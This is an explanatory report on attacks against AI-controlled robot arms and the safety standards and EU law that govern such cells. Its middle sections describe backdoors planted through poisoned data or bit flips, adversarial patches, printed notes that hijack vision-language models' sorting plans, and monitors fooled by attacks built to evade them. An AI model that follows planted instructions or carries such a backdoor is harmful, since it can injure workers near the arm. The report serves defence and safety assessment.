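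A smaller result from Gao and colleagues matters more for injuries. In tests on recorded camera images, three bit changes reversed the gripper command in 99% of steps and left the arm's motion almost unchanged. In the example cell, the arm could swing normally but let go of the part on the way. Gao and colleagues also tried to plant a hidden trigger by changing bits, but normal behaviour collapsed too. *FlipVLA* (2026) has since described backdoors planted only through bit changes.

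Protecting only the most sensitive weights has had mixed results. In OpenVLA, protecting 3.1% of the weights kept success at 60% after 100 changes to other weights, but protecting 14% of the part of π0 that generates actions did not help. Gao and colleagues estimate that parity data for a whole model of 7 billion weights would take about 0.9 GB of extra memory, a modest amount for one industrial PC. Dedicating the PC to the controller would also remove the other program that the attack depends on.

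### Objects and patterns in view

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to mislead a vision model. The attacker has to get it into the camera's view, perhaps through a visitor or on a supplier's packaging. Designing one usually takes some knowledge of the model, but an attacker can use a public model as a stand-in for the policies that vendors fine-tune from it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) reports that when patches optimised on one group of simulated tasks were tried on three other groups, OpenVLA's success fell to 10% or less on all three. π0 was much less affected by two of the three patches tested on it.

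Adversarial patches also work on real arms. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an 18 cm printed square beside a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA. Across 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch drove a Franka arm to an action chosen by the attacker and held it still. The arm resumed work when someone removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

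Physical hardware offers some resistance to adversarial patches. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes this to clutter, motion blur and viewing angle, and to the smoothing of the arm's path, which can partly correct a bad command. Its patch still made a real robot fail in all of the few runs tested on a model that the attackers could not inspect.

These experiments count failed tasks, whereas in *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure violations of limits drawn from ISO/TS 15066. They told a UR3 arm, which was holding a knife, to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned and approached a person standing nearby.

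The attack altered the camera images, not any object in the scene, so a real attacker would need access to the camera's data stream. The team also computed the motions from recorded sequences and replayed them on the robot, which is easier than misleading a policy while it controls the robot. When the attacker had no access to the model's internals, the attack's success rate in their tests fell from 50% to 10%.

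### Instructions the model reads or hears

The example cell's policy takes only images as input and would not follow a written order. If the vendor replaced it with a model that can read, anyone able to leave a note in the bin could try to give it instructions, even with no technical knowledge.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables with a printed note on it and asked three general vision-language models to plan the sorting. The notes produced the attacker's intended choice in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes worded as orders from an operator or a safety system worked at least 56% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, while ordinary labels never worked. Stating the sorting rule in full made Gemini more vulnerable, apparently because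 there was then a rule for the notes to overwrite.

No arm moved in these trials, and all three models are older than those a vendor would choose today. In almost every successful attack, the model's explanation gave the note as the reason for its choice. A better camera would not fix this, because the model already sees the note clearly and follows it.

Telling the models to ignore text in the scene removed 75% to 100% of the successful attacks. Having the model check its plan in a separate step removed 85% to 100%, and blanking out all text removed all of them. Blanking suits a robot that picks metal parts from a bin, but not one that has to read package labels. It also doesn't stop orders that arrive through the job queue, which *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) treats as a separate route. In the example cell, those orders would come through the fleet server.

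*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attack that halts robots with short spoken safety phrases, such as a shouted order to stop. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the attack caused a hard stop in up to 98.3% of cases. Filtering out these phrases would also make the robot ignore a worker in real trouble. It is better for people to rely on the emergency stop button and keep the microphone as an extra way to stop the robot, accepting that it may cause needless stops.

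### Loss or delay of a cloud-hosted model

If the policy runs on the vendor's servers, an attacker can disrupt it by blocking or slowing the connection, without knowing anything about the model. An ordinary network fault can have the same effect.

The effect of losing the link to a remote policy depends on what the robot does while it waits. A remote policy commonly returns a short batch of actions. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes the LeRobot software, in which the robot requests more actions when its queue runs low. If the link fails, the arm carries out the remaining actions, which the policy chose from an old view of the scene. At 1.0 m/s, half a second of remaining actions moves the gripper half a metre.

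*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) measured how added delay affected a Franka arm putting a toy bear in a box, with ten attempts per setting. A method called VLASH succeeded ten times with no added delay, six times with 0.4 s and never with 1 s. A design that kept the camera processing and the final action step beside the robot succeeded eight times with a 1 s delay.

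Local processing therefore keeps the work going, but the arm's safety does not depend on it. To keep the arm safe, the industrial PC can apply an age limit to pictures, as with the networked camera, and bring the arm to rest with the gripper closed when pictures exceed that limit. The protective stop is unaffected because its scanner and wiring are inside the cell.

### What a subverted policy can do to the worker

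All these attacks end in commands to the arm and gripper, and the example cell's limits already allow for the worst of those. If the safety controller is intact, a subverted policy will mostly ruin parts, wreck the gripper and stop production. Some injuries are still possible:

- **Thrown parts.** The safety case assumed that slips are rare and that a partial screen stops 99 in 100. If a subverted policy lets go of all 300 parts an hour near the opening, about three an hour get past the screen, compared with the one a year that the integrator accepted. An attacker could also aim for the gap.
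- **Permitted contact.** Where the cell relies on power and force limiting, the policy can bump the worker again and again, each time just inside the limits, or turn the sharp edge of a part towards her.
- **Work inside the fence.** A technician beside the bin is in danger if the policy can still command the arm, so maintenance has to begin by disconnecting it.
- **Bypassed safeguards.** A policy that triggers the protective stop all day gives the staff a reason to disable the scanner.
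- **Bad products.** A part with hidden damage may injure someone long after it leaves the cell.

The first of these needs a change to the cell, such as a full screen or a safety function that keeps the gripper closed except over the bin and the trays. The protection from either measure doesn't depend on how often the policy commands the gripper to open.

The risk is much greater if a neural network detects the people. A patch on someone's jacket or a trigger planted in training could make the detector miss that person, and the arm would keep moving even though no component had failed. The allowance of one miss in 25 million entries was based on random misses, but an attacker can cause a miss on every entry. The published attacks described here targeted policies, so their success rates do not apply to person detectors, but both kinds of model take camera images as input.

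### What the defences achieve

Bühler and Schutera argue for recording who made each demonstration, on which robot and when, to defend against poisoned data, particularly where strangers contribute to shared datasets. These records don't help when an attacker controls a trusted operator's computer, and nobody has yet established the smallest number of poisoned episodes an auditor could detect.

Retraining on clean data sounds like a remedy but works poorly. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* gives results for one simulated group of tasks:

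| Countermeasure | Attacker's task completed, trigger present | Instructed task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps of clean retraining | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps of clean retraining | 73.4% | 90.2% |
| Compressing the camera images | 75.2% | 92.4% |
| Blurring the camera images | 72.6% | 91.0% |

Even this small improvement probably comes partly from the model getting worse at everything. A vendor who starts from a poisoned public model may therefore pass on the backdoor even after many rounds of retraining.

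Signature checks reliably detect changes made to a model file between the vendor and the cell, but they don't detect poisoning during training, because a vendor who doesn't know a model is poisoned will sign it as usual.

Checks on the camera input can work if they use information that the attacker can't easily change. Wang and colleagues noticed that patches which work across many tasks disturb the model's perception of the robot. Their software uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and compares this with where the model's visual features place it. If the two disagree, the software hides the suspicious regions from the model. A WidowX arm picked up a toy duck in 19 of 20 attempts normally, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

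Wang and colleagues also designed patches to evade the check, but those that evaded it lost most of their effect. The check can still miss a patch that changes only how the model perceives the parts. It may also miss backdoors, because the trigger can be an ordinary object in plain view, like the blue cup in the other experiment.

Tests against an attacker who knows about the defence are essential, because results from cruder attacks alone can badly mislead an assessor. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examined a monitor that compares a model's written plan with its actions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.996 against crude word swaps but 0.493 and 0.259 against attacks designed to avoid it.

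Combining different kinds of sensors is the strongest way to protect people. A printed pattern that confuses a camera doesn't change the distance a laser scanner measures, and a sensor that measures the gripper's opening can reveal a second part that the camera missed. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that false laser signals can also impair obstacle detection. But if the camera and the laser scanner can each stop the arm, an attacker has to fool both at the same moment.

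### The case for fixing ordinary flaws first

The attacks described here may be more elaborate than an attacker needs. They all come from researchers' tests, and ordinary software offers easier ways in. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a weakness in LeRobot, the platform that Bühler and Schutera used. The programs that pass observations and actions between the robot and a remote policy accepted data without a login or encryption, so anyone who could reach them over the network could run their own code. The severity score is 9.3 out of 10. An attacker with that access can command the arm directly, without using a printed patch.

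The sceptic is right to put known software flaws first. Updating LeRobot or closing its network port takes an afternoon and removes a proven attack route, whereas no known procedure can show that a model is free of backdoors.

But an update does not remove the other routes. A note in a bin or a patch on a box needs no network connection, so it works on an isolated cell. A poisoned dataset can reach a plant whose own computers have no known flaws. An intruder can also combine the two kinds of attack by using an ordinary flaw to enter the vendor's training server and leaving a backdoor in the next model. The vendor may repair the server within a week and still send the signed model to every customer. At the example cell, the first sign might be a few more dropped parts than usual, which the staff would probably blame on oil.

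## Protecting safety functions from tampering

Unplugging the fault-code cable closes one route into the example cell's safety controller. The integrator still has to decide how well to protect the remaining routes, such as the laptop that configures the controller. The required performance level shows how much protection is enough against random faults, but not against attacks, because the calculation behind it assumes that faults occur by chance and mostly one at a time.

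### Why failure rates do not describe attacks

Consider a stop circuit with two channels, either of which can halt the arm. Each channel develops dangerous faults at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and a self-test every $T$ hours finds them. A small share of faults, $\beta$, disables both channels at once, for example when the cabinet overheats. The circuit loses both channels at a rate of roughly

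$$\lambda_{\text{both}} \approx \lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

The first term covers two separate faults between tests, and the second covers faults with a shared cause. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$ per hour, $T$ is 24 hours and $\beta$ is 2%, the total is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, within the PL d band. A single channel would fail about 50 times as often.

An attacker who loads a smaller scanner zone defeats both channels in one step because they use the same settings. The self-test compares the channels and reports no fault because they agree.

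There is also no sensible value for the rate $\lambda$. Once somebody publishes a way to break into a safety controller, every cell that uses that controller immediately becomes easier to attack. An attacker also chooses which machine to attack and when, which an average rate can't reflect.

Attackers change their methods as tools and defences change, so past incidents are weak evidence about next year. Estimating the rate of attacks from those incidents, as insurers do, would give a reassuringly low figure, because there is no publicly known case from the past two years of an outsider disabling a factory robot's safeguards. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard, therefore excludes the likelihood of becoming a target from the assessment. The designer has to assume that somebody will try to tamper with the safeguards, and assess how hard it would be to succeed.

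### Zones, conduits and security levels

In IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, the analysis also starts with the attacker. The integrator divides the system into zones, which are groups of devices that need similar protection, and controls what may pass through each of the links between them, called conduits.

In the example cell, the scanner, safety controller and stop circuit can form one zone. The motion controller, industrial PC and PLC form another, and the plant network and the vendor's servers lie outside both. A conduit may carry fault codes out of the safety zone but no commands into it. If the safety controller shared a zone with the industrial PC, the integrator would have to protect every device in that zone as strictly as the safety controller.

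Each zone gets a target security level based on the attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casually | A technician connects to the wrong robot |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, general skills and few resources | A contractor tries default passwords found online |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, knowledge of industrial control and moderate resources | A criminal group includes someone who can program safety controllers |
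| 4 | An attacker with the same kind of knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation | A state agency prepares for a year |

A zone can need different security levels for different kinds of protection. IEC 62443 defines seven kinds: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. A zone's seven levels together are called a vector. ESCG (2023), a security group for European train control, derived its vectors from a description of the system, its zones, and the resources and knowledge of each type of attacker.

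These levels rank attackers but don't measure risk. Level 2 doesn't correspond to a number of attacks per million hours, and two assessors can reasonably disagree about who would attack a picking cell. The scale also depends on expertise being scarce. If AI models can find and operate a robot arm as quickly as they did in Booz Allen's laboratory test, an attacker with general skills may be able to do what used to require a specialist.

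IEC's technical specification TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), applies the series to the safety-related controls of machines. It does not cover rewiring or physical bypasses. If a worker bridges the scanner's output with a wire to avoid needless stops, the integrator has to address that as foreseeable misuse in the ordinary risk assessment.

### What ISO 10218 adds

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* standard covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", so theft of production data is outside its scope unless it leads to a hazard. One clause, less than a page long, covers cybersecurity in the robot's design, and another covers the cybersecurity information that the manufacturer must include in the instruction handbook. Separate clauses cover the settings of the safety functions and their communications, both likely targets of an attack. Part 2 has its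 own cybersecurity requirements for applications and cells.

Part 1 makes ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 binding by reference, but not IEC 62443. A manufacturer can therefore conform to Part 1 without reaching any particular IEC 62443 security level, and an integrator who wants a specific level should require it in the purchase contract.

Smaller manufacturers may find even the basic work difficult. In the controller maker KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), the company's Christian Leng predicted that small and medium-sized robot suppliers could not maintain security continuously and would turn to service providers or platform suppliers. KEBA sells such a platform. If Leng is right, robots from several brands will run the same control software and share its flaws.

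### The draft EN 50742

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, is writing a more detailed procedure in EN 50742, a planned standard that supports the EU's new machinery regulation. It deals with corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software, data or signals that could make a machine hazardous. CENELEC has not yet published it. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, national standards bodies were voting on the final draft in early October 2026. The draft that CENELEC circulated for comment in December 2025 sets out the procedure, although details may have changed since.

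The designer starts from the ordinary risk assessment because, according to CENELEC, tampering creates no new hazards but can defeat the safeguards against existing ones. The designer then lists what those safeguards depend on, such as the stop program, the scanner zone and the sensor signals, along with every interface through which someone could alter them. These interfaces include single wires and service tools that a technician plugs in temporarily.

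The designer then describes the security context, the protection provided by the machine's surroundings. Traxler (2026), in *Security-Anforderungen der Maschinenverordnung*, explains it as a statement of who may do what to the machine and under which conditions. For example, a maintenance technician might be allowed to change settings, while an operator may only start and stop the machine. The designer removes weaknesses where possible, reduces the rest, and gives the customer the information needed to guard against those that remain.

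Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. The level depends on the severity of the possible injury and on the attack potential, which combines the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure.

| SRSL | Situation | Main technical demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety function is completely isolated | None |
| 1 | An attack can succeed only in very specific circumstances | Login and permission to make changes, integrity checks at start-up, tamper seals |
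| 2 | An attack is reasonably likely | The same, plus periodic integrity checks and proof of origin when someone installs safety software |
| 3 | An attack is highly likely or almost certain, as with an internet connection | Unique identities, rights by role, cryptographic checks during operation, secure start-up |

If the possible injury is reversible, the designer may sometimes choose one level lower. CENELEC tells designers to ignore the likelihood of becoming a target, but then describes the levels by how likely an attack is. These statements are consistent if "likely" means likely to succeed once somebody tries.

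Finally, the designer chooses between two approaches. Approach A uses the draft's own measures, as in the table. Approach B uses IEC 62443, including its rules for the whole development process. For the machine's safety functions, Approach B requires selected measures at level 2 for identification, use control, integrity and availability, selected measures at level 1 for restricted data flow and response to events, and none for confidentiality.

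CENELEC treats the two approaches as equally acceptable. Approach A's requirements increase with the SRSL, but Approach B sets the same levels for a machine in a locked hall as for one on the internet. A designer who uses Approach B for an exposed cell should therefore check whether level 2 is enough.

### The example cell before and after connection

Suppose the example cell first ran without a network, and the integrator loaded each new policy from a USB stick. The emergency stop button cuts motor power through a relay with no settings or network port, but the other safety functions depend on settings that someone can change. A crushed hand may never heal, so the reduction for reversible injuries doesn't apply.

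The levels below are judgements based on CENELEC's descriptions. An assessor using the scoring tables in the draft's annex might rate some functions one level higher or lower.

| Safety function | Not connected | Connected, with fault-code cable | Connected, cable removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Speed cap and arm boundary | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gripper interlock | 1 | 3 | 2 |
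| Stopping-distance limit | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Restart interlock | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the unconnected cell is mostly at SRSL 1, because the integrator's laptop still connects to the safety controller. Malware on that laptop could shrink the scanner's zone, but its author would have to prepare the change without seeing the cell and could not choose when the arm moves towards the worker.

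Because of the fault-code cable, an intruder from the internet needs only a password to reach the safety controller. This justifies SRSL 3 for every function whose settings the intruder could change.

Removing the cable doesn't bring the protective stop back to SRSL 1, because an attacker can still study the cell through its logs and images, infect the laptop to shrink the zone, and use the policy to swing the arm while the worker is reaching in. The attack takes two break-ins, but both are feasible, so SRSL 2 is reasonable. If the laptop were used only for this cell, and never for e-mail, there would be a good argument for returning to SRSL 1.

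Two functions stay at SRSL 3 because they depend on the motion controller, which is still on the network. The motion controller stores the payload setting used to limit the stopping distance, and it accepts a command to clear a protective stop. To lower both functions to SRSL 2, the integrator can store the heaviest possible payload in the safety controller and allow only a wired button to clear the stop. This costs less than adding cryptographic protection to the motion controller, and it also guards against an ordinary software fault.

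### The measures that matter most

Safety functions are harder to tamper with if the safety controller accepts no changes from the network. *Security for Safety* (Willert, 2026) recommends running safety functions on separate hardware in their own network segment, and suggests safety relays without any network capability for simple machines. Willert works for Pilz, which sells such relays, but the argument is sound, since nobody can send a remote command to a device that has no network port. A controller with a network port needs a physical key switch that blocks new programs. The Triton attackers were helped by a key left in the programming position. To prevent this, the integrator can wire the switch so that the arm won't run automatically until someone turns the key back.

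Everyone who may change the robot's safety limits (the scanner zone, speed cap or arm boundary) needs a personal login, because a shared password doesn't identify who made a change. Many safety controllers also calculate a checksum over all their settings, which staff can compare with the value recorded at acceptance. An attacker who has altered the screen can make it show the old value, so staff also need a check that doesn't depend on a display. At the start of each shift, someone can push a test rod across a line painted on the floor and confirm that the arm stops. This test would reveal a shrunken scanner zone, although an attacker could still shrink it later in the shift.

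The manufacturer signs the controller's software by calculating a short fingerprint of the program file and encoding it with a secret key. The controller uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the manufacturer and hasn't changed. The controller should also refuse old versions, because those with known flaws still have valid signatures. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign any program, so the manufacturer should keep it off any computer connected to the internet.

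**Logs of changes.** Under the December draft, the machine has to record changes to safety software and settings automatically, and keep each record for at least five years. Each record has to show the type of change and let investigators put events in order. Deleting the log must also leave a record. The draft doesn't require a record of attempts that changed nothing, but an integrator should log failed logins anyway, since they may be the only warning before an intruder gets in. A second copy of the log outside the cell makes it harder for the intruder to erase the evidence.

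**One-way links.** A data diode sends light through a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can return. It suits fault codes, which let a technician in the office see which emergency stop was pressed or where a light curtain was interrupted. It doesn't suit the connection to the model vendor, because retrained models have to come back. The integrator can send images out through a diode and have staff bring in each model separately, after checking its signature. This is slower than an automatic update, but it prevents the vendor's servers from changing the policy while the worker is at the trays.

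### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The advice isn't binding, and most picking cells are outside its intended audience, but much of it applies to them.

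The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They give the models' unreliability as the reason, including their tendency to make things up. The example cell follows this advice, but a cell that relied on a vision-language-action model to decide when to stop for a person would not.

The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no standing access to the plant's network. Pushing data is less secure than using a data diode, because ordinary software usually has to accept replies, but it removes the permanent outside access that a remote-maintenance router provides.

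Their request for a human in the loop is harder to apply. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without human oversight, because of safety and delay. A picking policy issues several commands a second, too many for a person to review in time. In the example cell, the safety controller's limits have to replace that review. A person can sensibly approve a new model or a restart after an unexplained stop.

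CISA and its partners also recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual work. The integrator of the example cell could keep a programmed routine for parts in fixed positions, or plan for workers to fill trays by hand. Without a fallback, a manager who suspects tampering has to either stop production or keep running a policy that may have been altered. The agencies warn that staff can lose manual skills when they rely on AI, so staff need to practice the fallback regularly.

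The buyer can use the contract with the model vendor to specify where the vendor hosts the model, whether it can run on site without a constant connection, and how to switch off its AI features. The vendor should also agree in the contract to report any sign that the model can take inappropriate action.

CENELEC requires no confidentiality for safety functions, presumably because reading a stop program does not injure anyone. The agencies, however, consider network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information highly valuable to attackers. Seeing a scanner zone's current shape, for example, would help someone planning to shrink it. The vendor needs pictures of parts to retrain the model, but not the safety controller's configuration.

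### When security and safety conflict

Security measures can slow a safety function down. For example, an encrypted connection that adds 20 ms to the protective stop's reaction time adds 52 mm to the required separation. CENELEC therefore requires designers to check that cryptography doesn't create a hazard by delaying the response. In the example cell, the scanner's direct wiring avoids this delay.

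Access control can also hinder a rescue. Suppose the arm pins a technician against the bin at night and the only person with a login is at home. Changes to limits should require a login, but nobody should need one to press the emergency stop, release a brake or push the arm away without motor power. These actions need clear physical controls. Releasing a brake can let the arm drop, so rescuers need to know how to support it.

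Some urgent work requires extra access, for instance when a failed sensor stops the line and the usual engineer is ill. The plant can keep an emergency login in a sealed envelope. This login should allow diagnosis and slow movement under manual control, but not changes to the scanner zone or the speed cap. A broken seal shows that someone has opened the envelope, and staff can then replace the password. Without an emergency login, people will probably share the engineer's password.

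It is harder to decide how readily the machine should stop. IBF Solutions explains that a machine must enter a safe state when it detects an irregularity in its safety-control data. This protects the worker, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to halt production. If one garbled message stops the cell and staff need five minutes to check and restart it, one such message every 15 minutes cuts its working time by a third. If this continues, staff may raise the alarm threshold or bypass the check. Stopping can also make a two-legged robot fall.

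The response to possible tampering should depend on what looks suspicious. If the safety controller's settings fail a check, the arm has to stop, whatever the downtime costs. Strange traffic between the plant network and the vendor doesn't show whether those settings have changed. In that case, if the industrial PC shows no sign of tampering, the integrator can cut the outside link and continue with the last approved policy. Putting safety signals on their own wires also helps, because an outsider then can't send the message that triggers the stop. Repeated unexplained stops should be investigated before anyone makes the check less sensitive.

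### What a product certificate shows

Techman Robot (2026) announced in October that its TM AI Cobot S Series had been certified to IEC 62443-4-2 at security level 2 after an assessment by DEKRA, an inspection company. The robots combine an arm with built-in vision and AI. The standard covers components, so the certificate is evidence that the robot has certain security capabilities, such as ways to identify users and protect its software. Because DEKRA assessed the robots independently, the certificate is better evidence than a manufacturer's own declaration.

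The certificate doesn't show that an integrator has switched those capabilities on. IEC 62443 distinguishes a product's security capabilities from the security an installed system achieves, and a level 2 robot may have very little protection if it uses a shared password on an open network. Traxler divides the work in a similar way. Component makers provide the means of authentication, and machine builders enable them and assess tampering for the whole machine.

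The arm's certificate also does not cover the rest of the cell, including links such as the fault-code cable. It does not address how often the protective stop fails, whether the training data contain a backdoor, or what the policy does when someone holds a printed patch in front of the camera. Level 2 is designed to protect against attackers with simple means and general skills, not specialists in robot controllers.

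Automation World's *Beckhoff Products Meet Growing CRA and Machinery Regulations* reports that systems using Beckhoff's EtherCAT network can be certified to IEC 62443-3-3, the system standard, even if the individual devices have no certificates. CENELEC's draft likewise allows a weaker component if the surrounding system makes up for the weakness, provided the component's instructions list what it lacks.

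An integrator buying a certified arm should therefore ask for the assessed software version, the settings the assessor used, and any protection the assessor expected from the surrounding network. If the assessor assumed a firewall, the integrator has to install one.

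## Getting the cell approved

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires an authority to approve an ordinary robot cell before it starts operating. In the EU, the integrator usually assesses the cell and declares that it complies. An outside assessor is required only for certain safety functions, including some that use machine learning, so whether one is needed depends partly on which functions the integrator assigns to the model.

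### The order of approval in the EU

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. For a cell built to order, the handover date usually determines which of the two laws applies, even if an identical cell was handed over earlier under the directive.

Approval starts with the suppliers. A bare arm is partly completed machinery, so its maker issues a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. The makers of the scanner and the safety controller assess those devices as separate products. The integrator then becomes the legal manufacturer of the cell because, under EU law, machines that work together as a whole count as one machine. An employer that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties as an integrator.

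The integrator carries out the risk assessment, identifies which essential health and safety requirements in Annex III apply, and compiles technical documentation showing how the cell meets them. Once the cell has passed its assessment, the integrator signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The signature makes the integrator responsible for the whole cell, including a policy someone else trained.

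Authorities mostly get involved afterwards. They can ask for the documentation for at least 10 years, and for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software that humans can read and understand. A file of weights hardly fits that definition, so it is unclear how much of a learned policy an authority could demand. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to withdraw a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. The employer has to satisfy national workplace law.

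Annex I, a two-part list of higher-risk products, determines who may carry out the assessment. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has authorised for this work. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published. Authorities therefore presume that a product built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

| Place in Annex I | Who assesses the product |
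|---|---|
| Not listed | The manufacturer |
| Part B | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards for that kind of product cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A | Always a notified body |

Annex I does not list robot cells. Part B includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, so it covers the example cell's safety controller and scanner. Part A has six categories, according to the European Parliament, and two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components that carry out safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machinery with systems of this kind built in.

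A notified body can examine a specimen of a product type, assess the manufacturer's quality system, or inspect a single unit, which suits a one-off cell. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a notified body assessing a machine with a built-in learning system examines only that system. The integrator still has to assess the rest of the machine. A cell does not need another outside assessment merely because it contains a bought-in learning safety component that a notified body has already assessed.

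Certificates issued under the 2006 directive stay valid until they expire, but according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering AI, cybersecurity, or both.

### Requirements on corruption and control

Points 1.1.9 (corruption) and 1.2.1 (safety and reliability of control systems) of Annex III make much of the earlier advice on tampering legally binding. Both apply regardless of who assesses the cell.

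| Requirement | Point | What it could mean in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation | 1.1.9 | Neither a laptop nor the vendor's server can change the scanner's zone without permission |
| The manufacturer must identify and protect software and data that are critical for compliance | 1.1.9 | The list includes the stop program, the scanner's zone and the speed cap |
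| The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely | 1.1.9 | A display on the cabinet gives the installed versions |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, legitimate or not | 1.1.9 | The safety controller logs every new setting |
| Controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazard | 1.2.1 | The safety controller accepts no programs from the network |
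| A log of interventions and safety software versions must be available for five years after each upload | 1.2.1 | The integrator keeps a copy outside the cell |
| No part that the machine holds may fall or fly out | 1.2.1 | A screen, a speed cap and a gripper interlock contain the metal parts |

The last requirement is easy to overlook because it sits among the rules on control systems. It applies even if the policy usually grips well. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible, but a full screen is well within the state of the art.

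EN 50742, the planned standard on protection against corruption, is meant to give manufacturers a recognised way to meet most of these requirements. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked for a later start date because such standards were not ready. In April 2026, the European Commission told its expert group that it foresaw no delay. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a plan B anyway.

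Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the integrator of an unlisted cell can work without the standard but has to justify the chosen measures in the technical documentation. Scanners, however, are in Part B, so the maker of a new one needs a notified body if no harmonised standard covers corruption. An integrator planning a cell for early 2027 should therefore ask suppliers which certificates they have and which requirements those certificates cover.

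Point 1.2.1 has further rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software carries out a safety function, the system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

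These extra rules cover control systems in general, so they could apply to a picking policy that has no safety function. The arm boundary in the safety controller would keep the policy within its movement space, but keeping it within its task is harder. If the worker drops a glove into the bin and the policy puts the glove in a tray, the arm has stayed inside its boundary but arguably not within its task. The integrator can define the task broadly enough to include foreign objects and then assess the risks of handling them. Whether these rules apply to the policy at all depends on what "self-evolving" means.

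### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define the term. Intertek (2025), a testing company, sets out two readings. The narrow reading covers only AI that keeps learning after deployment. The broad one also covers models that adapt their parameters in training and then stay fixed, as the vast majority of deployed systems do. Intertek leans towards the broad reading, which would also increase demand for the assessments it sells.

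The best evidence for the narrow reading is in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which states that compulsory outside assessment should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving". A frozen network fits that description because it will treat the same image the same way next year. Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise during the machine's lifecycle from its "intended evolution", which makes most sense if the machine evolves after the sale.

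Supporters of the broad reading can cite the rest of the same sentence in the preamble, which says the exempt software is also "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A neural network learns to recognise a crouching worker from data and is not programmed to do so. The preamble lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons for outside assessment. A person detector that is frozen after training still depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. It would be odd to require an outside assessor for these reasons and then exempt most systems with these properties.

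The narrow reading fits the wording better. "Self-evolving" is a strange way to describe something that cannot change, and legislators who wanted to cover every trained model could have stopped at "using machine learning approaches". However, the broad reading fits the purpose stated in the preamble. The preamble only helps to interpret the law, but a court could give that purpose more weight.

Neither reading neatly fits the example cell's policy, which changes only when the vendor retrains it. If engineers choose the data, test the result and decide whether to release it, the vendor is changing the model. But if a pipeline retrains the model on the cell's own images every night and installs it without anyone's approval, the system as a whole looks self-evolving, even though the weights stay fixed during the day.

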